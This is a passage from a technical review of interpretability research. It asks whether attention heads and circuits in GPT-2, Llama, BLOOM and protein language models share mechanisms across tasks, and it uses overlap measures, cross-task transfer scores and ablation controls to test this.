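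Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching and reported that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of 32 heads (78%). Only the IOI circuit includes the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only the Colored Objects circuit includes the three content gatherers. Since 25 + 4 + 3 = 32, the 78% is an intersection over union (IoU). The circuits have 29 and 28 heads, and random sets of those sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two. If both circuits could draw on only the same half of the model's heads, they would still share just four or so by chance.

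For comparison, the paper also maps circuits for Greater-Than and for naming a country's capital. It reports that 22% of the Greater-Than circuit's components also appear in the Colored Objects circuit and 17% in the IOI circuit, while 25% of the capitals circuit's components appear in each. These percentages count MLP blocks, which the IOI and Colored Objects circuits exclude by design. MLP blocks make up nine of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit and nine of the 16 in the capitals circuit.

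If we count only heads, Greater-Than shares four of its nine heads with Colored Objects and three with IOI, and the capitals task shares four of its seven with both. IOI and Colored Objects still overlap the most, with each circuit sharing more than 85% of its heads with the other. But the less similar tasks share more heads than the published percentages suggest.

### Evidence that the heads do the same job

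The first check is to look at where the heads attend and what they write. In IOI, the mover heads attend from the last word of the prompt to the correct name. In Colored Objects, the same heads attend to the colour words in the list. In both tasks, the more a head attends to a word, the more its output raises that word's logit. Merullo and colleagues also ran the model on repeated random sequences, and found that the heads they had identified as detecting repetition also detected it there.

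Attention patterns can mislead, because a head may attend to a word without passing on anything that matters. Merullo and colleagues therefore also blocked the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, and accuracy dropped to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

Their best-known experiment is on the four heads that only the IOI circuit uses, which are three inhibition heads and the negative mover head. They reasoned that the model should make fewer mistakes if its inhibition heads acted on the wrong colours, so they forced all four heads to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. It rose to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads, and to 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

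The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the heads attend to the wrong colours, and the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Making such a head attend to the wrong answers would improve accuracy on almost any task with a fixed set of options.

The mover heads' response is more informative, because inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the mover heads attend. After the intervention on Colored Objects, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads whose contributions grew most tended to be those that path patching had already identified as mover heads (rank correlation 0.69). So the connection from inhibition heads to mover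 heads works on colours much as it does on names.

However, GPT-2 Medium doesn't use that connection to solve Colored Objects. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the listed colours and the answer to the solved example. Replacing the heads' activations with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Merullo and colleagues suspect a bottleneck because the content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late.

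The experiment therefore shows that the inhibition heads can do their IOI job on Colored Objects, but only when researchers control where they attend. It supports a shared job for the mover heads, which respond to the same signal in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues also don't report forcing other heads from the same layers to attend to the wrong colours, which would have shown how much of the effect is specific to these four heads.

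A short description of a shared head's job can also leave out its quirks. Head 19.15 (layer 19, head 15) is a mover head in both tasks, but it copies "brown" too readily, even from the solved example. This accounts for many of the model's errors.

### The overlap shrinks in larger GPT-2 models

Merullo and colleagues repeated the last step of the analysis in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, comparing the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to reach the same result, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

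They then checked what the top IOI heads in each model did on Colored Objects. The five shared heads in GPT-2 Large all acted as mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top IOI heads acted as mover heads on both tasks and a fifth acted as a negative mover head on both, but none of the five was in the top ten for Colored Objects. The measured overlap was therefore zero even though these heads behaved the same way on both tasks. A top-ten list is a very strict cut-off for a model with 1,200 heads. The analysis was also preliminary and didn't trace the earlier steps of either algorithm.

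### Counting in digits, words and months

IOI and Colored Objects look different but turned out to have similar algorithms. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies tasks that are plainly alike: continuing a sequence of digits, number words or months. In a typical prompt for GPT-2 Small, three or four people were born in successive months, and the text stops where the next month should come. The digit and number-word prompts use the same templates. The corrupted prompts replace the sequence with random items of the same kind, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4".

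Lan and colleagues removed heads and MLP blocks one at a time and kept those whose removal brought performance below 80% of the full model's. The paper lists the heads in each circuit and in the standard IOI circuit, so readers can compute the overlaps.

| Pair of circuits | Heads in each | Shared | Expected by chance | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and number words | 14 and 19 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
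| Digits and months | 14 and 13 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| Number words and months | 19 and 13 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| Digits and IOI | 14 and 26 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Number words and IOI | 19 and 26 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.10 |
| Months and IOI | 13 and 26 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.05 |

The sequence circuits share five to seven times as many heads with each other as random sets would, but they overlap with the IOI circuit only about as much as random sets would. Part of this contrast may come from the methods, since Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit differently. The shared templates also contribute, because they repeat phrases such as "born in", and head 0.1, whose removal does the most damage on average, detects repeated words of any kind. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this head doesn't seem specific to sequences.

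They tested narrower descriptions of what the other important heads do. One prompt contained months in the right order and digits in random order. In head 1.5, digits attended to digits and months to months. In head 4.4, only the months attended to one another, so this head seems to detect items that follow in sequence. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the last position, where head 9.1 attends strongly to the most recent item.

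Head 9.1 seems to supply the next item. To test this, Lan and colleagues applied the head's output weights to the model's early representation of a number and checked whether the next number was among the five highest-scoring words. This was true for 87% of digits and 91% of number words, compared with an average of about 3% across all heads.

But head 9.1 did not produce the next month when given a month. Given "August", its top outputs included "eighth" and "ninth". Removing it still damaged the months circuit more (43%) than the circuits for digits (35%) or number words (28%). The head outputs the next item in only two of the three tasks, but it may indicate a position in an order in all three, with a later component turning that position into a month. MLP block 9 is a plausible candidate for that component, because the model's provisional answer changes from the last item to the next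 one at that block in 97% of the months prompts and at least 91% of the others.

Lan and colleagues also ran the circuits on one another's tasks. The number-word circuit preserved 87% of the model's performance on digits, while the digit circuit preserved only 48% on number words, which is consistent with number words needing extra heads. The IOI circuit scored below zero on all three tasks.

They found counterparts of two of these heads in Llama-2-7B. Head 5.25 detects items in sequence, as head 4.4 does in GPT-2 Small, and head 20.17 supplies the next item. They couldn't determine what a third important head, 16.0, does. When they set all 80 to 90 heads of any one sequence circuit to zero, Llama failed on 92% to 100% of the two-digit additions and subtractions it had previously got right. Setting 100 random heads to zero made it fail on 20% to 33%, but the random sets excluded the 16 heads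 common to all three circuits and weren't matched by layer. The difference suggests that arithmetic depends on some of the same heads, but removing so many at once can't show what any of them contributes.

### The same task in English and Chinese

If a head's job is to copy the name that occurs only once, it should do so in any language the model knows. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Same But Different*, using English and Chinese IOI prompts on BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They recorded how often each head made a large contribution on 50 prompts per language. The frequencies for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English task on past-tense verbs. Many of the heads that the two English tasks share are also active on Chinese IOI, so some of the 0.72 correlation probably comes from heads that are active on almost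 everything.

They then used path patching to find the heads that matter in each language, and used the tests from the original IOI study to identify their roles. The two circuits contained mostly the same heads, with the same roles.

Two separately trained models also arrived at similar algorithms, even though they have no shared components to count. GPT-2 Small, trained on English, and a Chinese model called CPM-distilled have the same architecture, and Zhang and colleagues found heads in both that detect the repeated name, inhibit attention to it and copy the other name. The circuits differ in how they suppress wrong answers. GPT-2 has negative mover heads that lower the probability of names, while CPM has a head that suppresses the repeated name.

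Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B on past-tense sentences, where the verb changes form after "yesterday" in English but not in Chinese. Three heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. Without them, the right verb in English fell an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of possible next words, and verbs in Chinese fell about 202 places.

The English-only part of the mechanism seems to lie mostly in the last few MLP blocks. Ablating them reduced English accuracy from 97% to 47%, while the share of Chinese prompts on which the right verb ranked first fell only from an already low 25.1% to 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues also describe two past-tense heads as crucial in English, but removing them barely changed the correct verb's rank. The heads mainly suppressed present-tense forms.

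*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) suggests that heads shared across languages do only partly the same job in each. It traces the signals that components of the multilingual model mGPT pass to one another on individual IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The prompts clustered first by sentence template, regardless of language, and then by language within each template. The components therefore carry some signals common to all four languages and others specific to one. The results were similar in Gemma-2 2B.

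### Stricter tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies test heads in larger models, and often use the same set of heads across tasks instead of searching for a new set on each one. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested a fixed set in a fairly small model, Pythia-410M. They selected eight heads using only artificial prompts made of repeated symbols, then removed those heads on a task of determining whether more reports support one state of affairs than another. Accuracy dropped by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random heads from the same layers. The heads clearly matter in both settings, but the ablation doesn't show whether they do the same thing in each.

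*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) sorts heads by function and tests them in several models. Masking the heads assigned to calculation caused errors in arithmetic but left retrieval and language largely intact, while masking the retrieval heads almost abolished retrieval. Shifting the heads' activations along directions associated with their functions improved performance on reasoning tasks. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that, in models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, making certain heads attend to a relevant word also improved translation across different language pairs and grammatical problems. As with the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, these improvements show what a head can do when researchers intervene on it, but the model may not use the head that way on its own.

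Another approach is to move a head's activation from one prompt to another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies which heads models of up to 70 billion parameters use for a task both when the prompt gives instructions and when it gives examples. To test whether these heads play similar roles, the study patches their activations from one prompt template into another and measures the change in accuracy.

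*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that this kind of test can easily mislead without controls. Quirke studied heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on simple problems with numbers, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads cut the probability of the right answer to time problems by a factor of about six. Restoring the leading head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But an activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something more general about the prompt than the instruction to add.

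None of the heads Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly, although the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. His method detected known transferable states in other settings, but he cautions that this doesn't prove it would detect one in these heads. The result also has limited bearing on mover heads, which copy whatever they attend to. They should carry a word from one prompt to another, but there is no reason to expect them to carry an operation.

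Mohapatra and Bassett provide the most direct evidence against heads having a fixed job. In their experiment on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, described earlier, the same two heads responded to different facts when the task changed. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, they also measured how one head affects another by nudging the first head's output by a fixed amount and recording the response of a later head. The response more than doubled when the question changed from whether a two-step path exists to whether a direct link exists, although the listed facts were identical.

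In Gemma and Qwen, they built a linear map that predicts how a later head's output changes when an earlier head's output does. They made one map for each of two tasks and tested both on a separate intervention. If the earlier head affected the later one in the same way in both tasks, the average of the two maps should predict about as well as the current task's own map. The task's own map had 53.6% less error than the average in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen, so the connection between these heads depends heavily on the task in Gemma and slightly in Qwen. A test that checks whether the later heads change in the predicted direction, like Merullo and colleagues', could miss such a difference.

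### A procedure for testing a shared role

Together, these studies suggest a way to test whether a head that appears in two circuits does the same job in both. One such head is 15.14 of GPT-2 Medium, an important mover head in both IOI and Colored Objects.

1. **State the role so that it could be wrong.** For example: "At the last position, this head attends to one of the candidate answers in the prompt and raises that word's logit." "Helps choose the answer" would be too vague.
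2. **Confirm that the head matters in both tasks.** Use path patching on fresh prompts, and record which components affect the head and which ones it affects. If it acts directly on the answer in one task and mainly through later heads in the other, the role is already in doubt.
3. **Compare what it reads and writes.** Label the words by function (right answer, wrong candidate, other) and measure the head's attention to each type, along with its effect on each word's logit. Include a third, unrelated task, since some heads are general-purpose, as Li and Subramani found across six tasks.
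4. **Redirect its attention.** In each task, force the head to attend to a wrong candidate. The logit of that word should rise in both. Do the same with other heads from the same layer to see how much of the effect is particular to this one.
5. **Move its output between tasks.** Take the head's output from an IOI prompt where it copies "Mary" and insert it at the last position of a Colored Objects prompt. The logit of "Mary" should rise. As a control, insert the output from a matched prompt where it copies "Matthew", which should raise "Matthew" instead. If both outputs raise both names equally, the head is carrying general information about the prompt.
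6. **Test its connections.** Change the earlier heads that direct it, and check that its attention shifts as predicted in both tasks. Then compare the size of the response as well as its direction.
7. **Check ordinary use.** Replace the head's output in unmodified runs with its output from a corrupted prompt, and confirm that performance drops on both tasks for the reason the role predicts. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium would fail here on Colored Objects.

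A head that passes steps 3 to 6 but fails step 7 can do the job in both tasks, though the model relies on it for that job in only one of them.

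## Running one task's circuit on another task

Testing each shared head takes several experiments, and two circuits may share dozens of heads, so it is quicker to test a whole circuit at once. Researchers run the model on task A's prompts with only task B's circuit intact and measure how much of its performance on A remains. This is the cross-task faithfulness of B's circuit on A. If the model does both tasks in the same way, B's circuit should be enough to do A.

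### The procedure

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, spell out the calculation. To run B's circuit on task A:

1. Find a circuit for each task from its own prompts.
2. Run the model on A's corrupted inputs and save every node's output.
3. Run it on A's clean inputs. Edges in B's circuit pass on what their source nodes now compute, and all other edges pass on the saved corrupted values.
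4. Score the output with A's metric and convert it to faithfulness on A.
5. Divide by the faithfulness of A's own circuit on A.

In symbols, step 4 gives

$$F(A,B) = \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the score on A with only B's circuit intact, and $m$ and $m_\varnothing$ are the full model's scores on A's clean and corrupted inputs. Step 5 gives $F(A,B)/F(A,A)$, which we can call the transfer score. Only the list of edges moves from one task to the other. No activation from B's prompts enters the calculation.

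Suppose we run the subject–verb agreement circuit on the Greater-Than task. The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", but only the edges in the agreement circuit carry the effects of the real start year. All other edges carry values from a corrupted prompt, where the war began in 1701. GPT-2 small scores 0.81 on the clean prompts and −0.46 on the corrupted ones, a gap of 1.27. If the Greater-Than circuit scored 0.62, it would recover 1.08 of that gap, for a faithfulness of 1.08/1.27, or 0.85. If the agreement circuit scored 0.10, its faithfulness would be 0.56/1.27, or 0.44, and its transfer score would be 0.44/0.85, or 0.52.

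A transfer score of 1 means B's circuit does as well on A as A's own circuit. B's circuit may still perform well short of the full model, since many researchers accept circuits that are only 85% faithful.

The order of averaging also affects the score. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues averaged the metric over all prompts and then computed one ratio. Kisako and colleagues compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios, so a prompt on which the clean and corrupted scores nearly coincide can dominate. Suppose these scores differ by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a circuit recovers 2 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The first method gives 2.3/4.1, or 0.56. The second averages 0.5 and 3, which gives 1.75. Dividing by $F(A,A)$ can also inflate the result when A's own circuit is poor. Kisako and colleagues recommend checking the raw metric and the undivided score before drawing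 conclusions from an apparent transfer.

Running task A's circuit on task B can give a very different result from running B's circuit on A. If B requires everything A does plus one more step, B's circuit should work on A, but A's circuit will lack the extra step and may fail completely on B. IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't measure this asymmetry.

### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues used the method in 2024 to test whether overlap predicts transfer. They began with six tasks, but there would be no transfer to predict if none of the circuits worked on another task. They therefore added three tasks that they expected to share mechanisms with the first six: two variants of Greater-Than and the capitals task in reverse. Earlier work had found that the Greater-Than circuit transfers to both variants.

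| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Metric | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the bag to | Mary | logits | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| Gender bias | The nurse said that | she | logits | 0.88 | −3.22 |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | above 41 | probability | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| Greater-Than (price) | The ring's price ranges from $1741 to $17 | above 41 | probability | 0.65 | −0.24 |
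| Greater-Than (sequence) | 1629, 1671, 1692, 1741, 17 | above 41 | probability | 0.90 | −0.75 |
| Capital to country | Tirana, the capital of | Albania | logits | 6.12 | −6.72 |
| Country to capital | Albania, whose capital | Tirana | logits | 6.78 | −6.86 |
| Agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | probability | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Hypernymy | diamonds, and other | gems | probability | 0.21 | −0.07 |

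The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that was at least 85% faithful. Some circuits came from true patching effects and others from a version of EAP-IG that measures the change in the model's whole output distribution, so part of the difference between two circuits may come from the scoring method.

| Tasks | Node IoU | Edge IoU | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than and its variants | at least 0.6 | about 0.4 | high in both directions |
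| The two capitals tasks | at least 0.6 | about 0.4 | high in both directions |
| Hypernymy and capital to country | 0.58 | much lower than for the related pairs | 0.61 one way, 0.2 the other |
| Most other pairs | from about 0.25 | often 0.05 to 0.15 | near zero |

Language models trained only on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". But GPT-2 small was presumably trained on both "Tirana, the capital of Albania" and "Albania, whose capital is Tirana", and Hanna and colleagues conclude from the capitals result that it retrieves both facts with similar mechanisms.

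Across all pairs, cross-task faithfulness correlated with node IoU at 0.86 and with edge IoU at 0.83. A linear fit on node IoU explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness, a fit on edge IoU explained 70%, and a fit on both explained 74%. Edge overlap therefore added essentially nothing to node overlap as a predictor, although edges seem to describe a mechanism more closely than nodes do.

The easy cases probably account for most of these high correlations. With nine tasks, there are 72 ways to run one task's circuit on another task's prompts. Eight of these involve the closely related pairs, where overlap and transfer are both high, and in most of the rest both are low. A researcher who needs to measure overlap is more likely to be studying a pair between these extremes.

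Node overlap predicted little about how well a circuit transferred to another task. The hypernymy circuit had a transfer score of 0.61 on naming the country of a capital, but the circuit for that task scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. Node IoU is the same in both directions (0.58 for this pair), so it cannot explain the difference. The price and sequence variants of Greater-Than had a node IoU of 0.64, only slightly higher, but their circuits transferred well in both directions.

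Even the 0.61 is less impressive in logits. On the capitals task, GPT-2 small favours the right country by 6.12 logits on clean prompts and the wrong one by 6.72 on corrupted prompts. If the task's own circuit is between 85% and 100% faithful, a transfer score of 0.61 means that the hypernymy circuit gives the right country an average lead between −0.1 and 1.1 logits, so the model might give the two countries almost equal probability. In the other direction, when the capitals circuit scores 0.2 on hypernymy, the model gives slightly more probability to wrong categories than to right ones.

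The same score would mean something different on IOI. The corrupted IOI prompts replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves the model undecided between Mary and John, so any score clearly above zero means the model prefers the right name. On the capitals task, the model prefers the wrong country until its score is about halfway up the scale. This difference is one reason to publish raw scores alongside the normalised ones.

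Hanna and colleagues also found that, within a single task, a circuit can have high node overlap with the hand-mapped circuit and still fail completely. The smallest circuit found by EAP that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-mapped IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had 51%. A circuit can include nearly all the right heads but lack the edges that would bring them the right information.

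Since transfer is asymmetric, an asymmetric measure of overlap might predict it better. One such measure is containment, the share of task A's circuit that is also in task B's. Hanna and colleagues computed it for nodes and edges. Containment correctly reflected the close relationships among the Greater-Than variants, and by this measure the hypernymy circuit covered many others. But it also overstated the similarity of some unrelated tasks, including hypernymy and all three versions of Greater-Than. Containment measures how much of A's circuit is present in B's, but not whether the missing part is essential.

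The nine-task result applies to GPT-2 small. The researchers repeated their single-task faithfulness tests in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but those tests don't measure how well overlap predicts transfer between tasks in the larger models.

### High overlap with poor transfer in string editing

Most of the nine tasks have little to do with one another. Mondorf and colleagues chose ten string-editing operations because they are closely related. *Copy* reproduces a string, *repeat* writes it twice, and *echo* writes it once and then repeats the last item. *Reverse* writes it backwards, *swap* exchanges the first and last items, and *shift* moves the first item to the end. The other four operations take two strings. *Append* writes them in order, *prepend* writes the second one first, and *remove first* and *remove second* each drop one of them.

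The circuits for *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* overlap with one another more than most pairs of circuits do, but they have low accuracy on one another's tasks, as the table shows. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the whole output is correct.

| Circuits X and Y | IoU | Accuracy of X's circuit on Y | Accuracy of Y's circuit on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *reverse*, *swap* | 0.42 | 1% | 27% |
| *swap*, *shift* | 0.38 | 7% | 0% |
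| *reverse*, *shift* | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| *echo*, *copy* | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| *repeat*, *copy* | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| *prepend*, *append* | 0.46 | 64% | 0% |
| *prepend*, *remove second* | 0.20 | 88% | 0% |

The pair with the lowest IoU in the table has one of the best transfers, while *reverse* and *shift* share far more of their neurons, yet neither circuit works on the other task. Even the 27% may overstate how well the *swap* circuit performs *reverse*, because the two operations give the same answer for sequences of two or three items.

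Noise in the extraction is an unlikely explanation. When Mondorf and colleagues trained the *prepend* mask with five random seeds, they got the same circuit every time, and report similarly reliable results for the other operations.

In most of the successful transfers, a circuit for a more demanding operation performs a simpler one. *Repeat* and *echo* both begin with a copy, so their circuits should be able to copy. But this kind of reasoning doesn't predict every result. A model could repeat a sequence by copying it twice, yet the *copy* circuit never gets a whole *repeat* prompt right.

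A circuit that keeps doing its own task can get a good average faithfulness score on a related one. The study measures faithfulness by comparing output probabilities, and the *copy* circuit scores 0.64 on *swap*. But copying and swapping give the same output everywhere except at the first and last items, and at those positions the circuit scores 0.01. Similarly, the *append* circuit scores 0.80 on *remove second* overall but only 0.11 where the answers differ, and its accuracy is 3%.

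The *repeat* circuit passes this stricter test on *copy*. The two tasks' answers first diverge at the end of the sequence, where *copy* stops and *repeat* starts again. The circuit scores 1.00 at that point, so it must still respond to the instruction in the prompt and stop when the instruction is to copy.

Mondorf and colleagues hold every neuron outside the circuit at its average value on the circuit's own task. When the *copy* circuit receives a *swap* prompt, 87% of the neurons are therefore fixed at values typical of copying. These neurons may push the model towards a copy, so they could cause part of the circuit's failure. Edge patching avoids this problem because the rest of the model processes a corrupted prompt from the task under test.

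The researchers also tried setting the neurons outside the circuit to zero. The transfers changed little for operations on two strings, but the patterns among *copy*, *repeat*, *echo* and the other single-string operations disappeared, so those patterns depend on the ablation method.

### Combining two circuits

If a circuit fails on another task because it lacks some parts, adding those parts should help. Mondorf and colleagues combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron in either one, and tested the combinations on all six single-string operations.

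| Circuits combined | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *repeat* and *reverse* | *echo* | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| *swap* and *reverse* | *shift* | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| *swap* and *repeat* | *reverse* | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| *swap* and *repeat* | *repeat* | 0% | 86% | 0% |

In the first row, neither circuit can do *echo* alone, but together they get most prompts right. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding one circuit shifts the other's activations into a range that suits a third operation. They present this as a sign that the network is somewhat modular.

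The result may also simply reflect the larger number of neurons. The full model can already do *echo*, and adding enough of the right neurons to any circuit will recover that ability. The published sizes and IoU imply that *repeat* and *reverse* together cover about 28% of the neurons, compared with 20% and 16% separately. To test whether the *reverse* circuit contributes something particular, one could add the same number of neurons from elsewhere in the model to the *repeat* circuit and measure its performance on *echo*.

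The last row of the table shows that perfect containment does not guarantee accuracy. The combination of *swap* and *repeat* contains every neuron of the *repeat* circuit, but its accuracy on *repeat* falls from 86% to zero. The *swap* neurons now contribute, and the neurons outside both circuits are now set to their averages on *swap* prompts. Either change might be enough to break the *repeat* circuit. The method always takes the averages from the first circuit's task, so combining the circuits in the opposite order can give a different result.

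### A protein circuit that covers two others

Protein language models provide a clearer example of one circuit covering others. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids much as a text model fills in words. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two of them, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use repeated segments. If a segment occurs twice in a protein and one amino acid is hidden in one copy, the model can find it in the other.

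They compared three versions of the task. The first used random sequences of 200 amino acids, each containing an exact repeat of 10 to 30 amino acids. The second used natural proteins with exact repeats. The third used natural proteins in which evolution had changed up to half of the amino acids in one copy of the repeat. Here they hid an amino acid next to one of the changes, so that the models couldn't rely on identical neighbours. Both models got over 99% of the exact repeats right and about 79% of the approximate ones. The circuit analysis used proteins on which the models did well.

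Pomerants and colleagues made the corrupted input by replacing each amino acid in the intact copy with the one that most often takes its place in evolution. They then found circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks that were at least 85% faithful, and repeated the comparison five times with different samples of proteins.

In ESM-3, the circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components of the circuits for the two exact-repeat tasks. It also transferred to both of those tasks with scores above 1, meaning that it did better than the circuits found specifically for them. It didn't necessarily do better than the full model, because those circuits are only about 85% faithful. The exact-repeat circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. The researchers conclude that all three tasks share a core mechanism and that the model adds further components for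 approximate repeats.

In ESM-C, as in ESM-3, only the approximate-repeat circuit transfers well to the other tasks, even though all three ESM-C circuits have about 25% of the model's components and overlap to a similar extent. This makes it less likely that the approximate-repeat circuit transfers in ESM-3 merely because it is larger, with about 17% of the components compared with about 14% for the others.

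The result is also fairly stable. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in at least one of ESM-3's approximate-repeat circuits across the five samples, 149 appeared in four or more. Pomerants and colleagues also tried corrupting the second copy in other ways, such as shuffling or hiding its amino acids. The method of corruption changed the size of the circuits, but circuits found with one method worked about equally well under another.

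The circuit for approximate repeats, the harder task, also handles exact repeats, which is evidence that the model doesn't need a separate route for exact matches. If it did need one, a circuit extracted from approximate repeats might have left it out and failed on exact repeats, even though an exact repeat is just an approximate repeat with no changes. The intact model could still have a separate route and use it.

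### What a transfer score can miss

**Large circuits.** Adding edges to a circuit should generally raise its transfer scores, because the full model has perfect faithfulness on every task. Hanna and colleagues think their hypernymy circuit works moderately well even on agreement and gender bias because it is much larger than their other circuits. In the string-editing study, the *prepend* circuit is the largest, with 39% of the neurons, and transfers best among the two-string operations. Size doesn't fully explain the results in that study, since the *append* circuit has 34% of the neurons but gets only 3% of *remove second* prompts right, while the smaller *remove first* circuit gets 55%.

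A fair comparison would require enlarging the other circuits to match the biggest one and running them all again. If an agreement circuit with as many edges as the hypernymy circuit also reached 0.61 on the capitals task, the original result would provide little information about hypernymy. Plotting the transfer score against circuit size would also show whether B's most important edges are enough for A, or whether A's performance returns only once the circuit includes much of the model.

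A few edges can determine a circuit's faithfulness score, such as the one from the token vectors to the first MLP block in GPT-2 small. Without that edge, the block processes the corrupted words and passes the result to the rest of the model. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more than EAP-IG's did with the circuit from true patching effects. EAP's circuit still had poor faithfulness, which Hanna and colleagues attribute to the missing edge.

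Two tasks could share almost their whole mechanism and still have a transfer score near zero because one edge fell just below the cut-off. To check for this, researchers can take the edges missing from B's circuit that score highest on task A, add them one at a time, and record the transfer score after each. If one or two edges bring the score close to 1, the tasks share far more than the first score suggested, but if it takes dozens, the low score reflects a larger difference between the tasks.

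To pass a transfer test, a circuit must also include every step the second task requires. GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit has most of the heads in its Colored Objects circuit but lacks the three content gatherers, which the model needs to do better than guessing on Colored Objects. The IOI circuit would probably fail on that task, even though the mover heads do the same job in both. Of the three meanings of "shared mechanism", transfer comes closest to testing whether two tasks use the same algorithm, and a failure leaves open whether individual heads do the same job.

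A high score shows that B's edges are sufficient for A when most of the model is processing a corrupted prompt, but not that the model normally uses them for A. GPT-2 small contains very different sets of edges that are each sufficient for IOI, so B's circuit might include a route to A's answer that the intact model seldom relies on. It might also include a shortcut that works on A's particular prompts.

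A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. It may reproduce the model's score while leaving out both components that lower the score and components that compensate for them. Hanna and colleagues expect that few circuits for a task would be both faithful and complete, which would make comparisons between such circuits more meaningful. But completeness is hard to test. The usual test ablates further random components in both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. This takes a lot of compute, and there is no known principled way to choose the ablations.

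Finding out what the model normally relies on requires removing the edges in B's circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If performance on A hardly changes, the model had another way to do A, however well B's circuit performed it alone.

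## Ablating shared and unshared parts to separate task mechanisms from general machinery

Ablating a circuit in an otherwise intact model shows how much the model relies on it for a task. But a large drop in performance doesn't show that the circuit is specific to that task. An MLP block that helps the model recognise words will be in the circuit for almost any task, and removing it will hurt performance on all of them. Two circuits can therefore overlap because their tasks share an algorithm, or because every task needs the same components.

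Researchers tell these cases apart by measuring how each ablation affects other tasks. A circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than it harms others. Hanna and colleagues criticize an earlier search for a "core linguistic region" because it lacked this comparison. Setting the region's parameters to zero damaged a model's abilities in several languages, but the earlier researchers didn't check whether it damaged language more than other abilities.

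### Which parts to ablate

Suppose the circuits for tasks A and B overlap, and C is an unrelated task. The table shows the expected results in two idealised cases.

| Ablated part | A and B share a mechanism that C doesn't use | A and B share only what every task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core of A and B | A and B fail, C survives | A, B and C all fail |
| Components only in A's circuit | A suffers if it needs extra steps | A suffers, B and C survive |
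| C's circuit | A and B mostly survive | A and B fail as well |
| Random components of the same number and type | Little effect | Little effect |

Without task C, the most important ablation would be uninformative, since removing the shared core damages A and B in both cases.

A third task can also suggest what the shared part does. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablates units in 20 models, chosen for their response to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. It concludes that these units also support pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means. Ablating them had a similar effect on keeping track of entities in a text, and a less consistent effect on other datasets. The two social abilities may overlap because both require the model to remember who and what the text has mentioned. The study's control was to ablate the least active units,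 which is a weak comparison because removing units that are hardly active should do little harm to any task.

### Six tasks in five models

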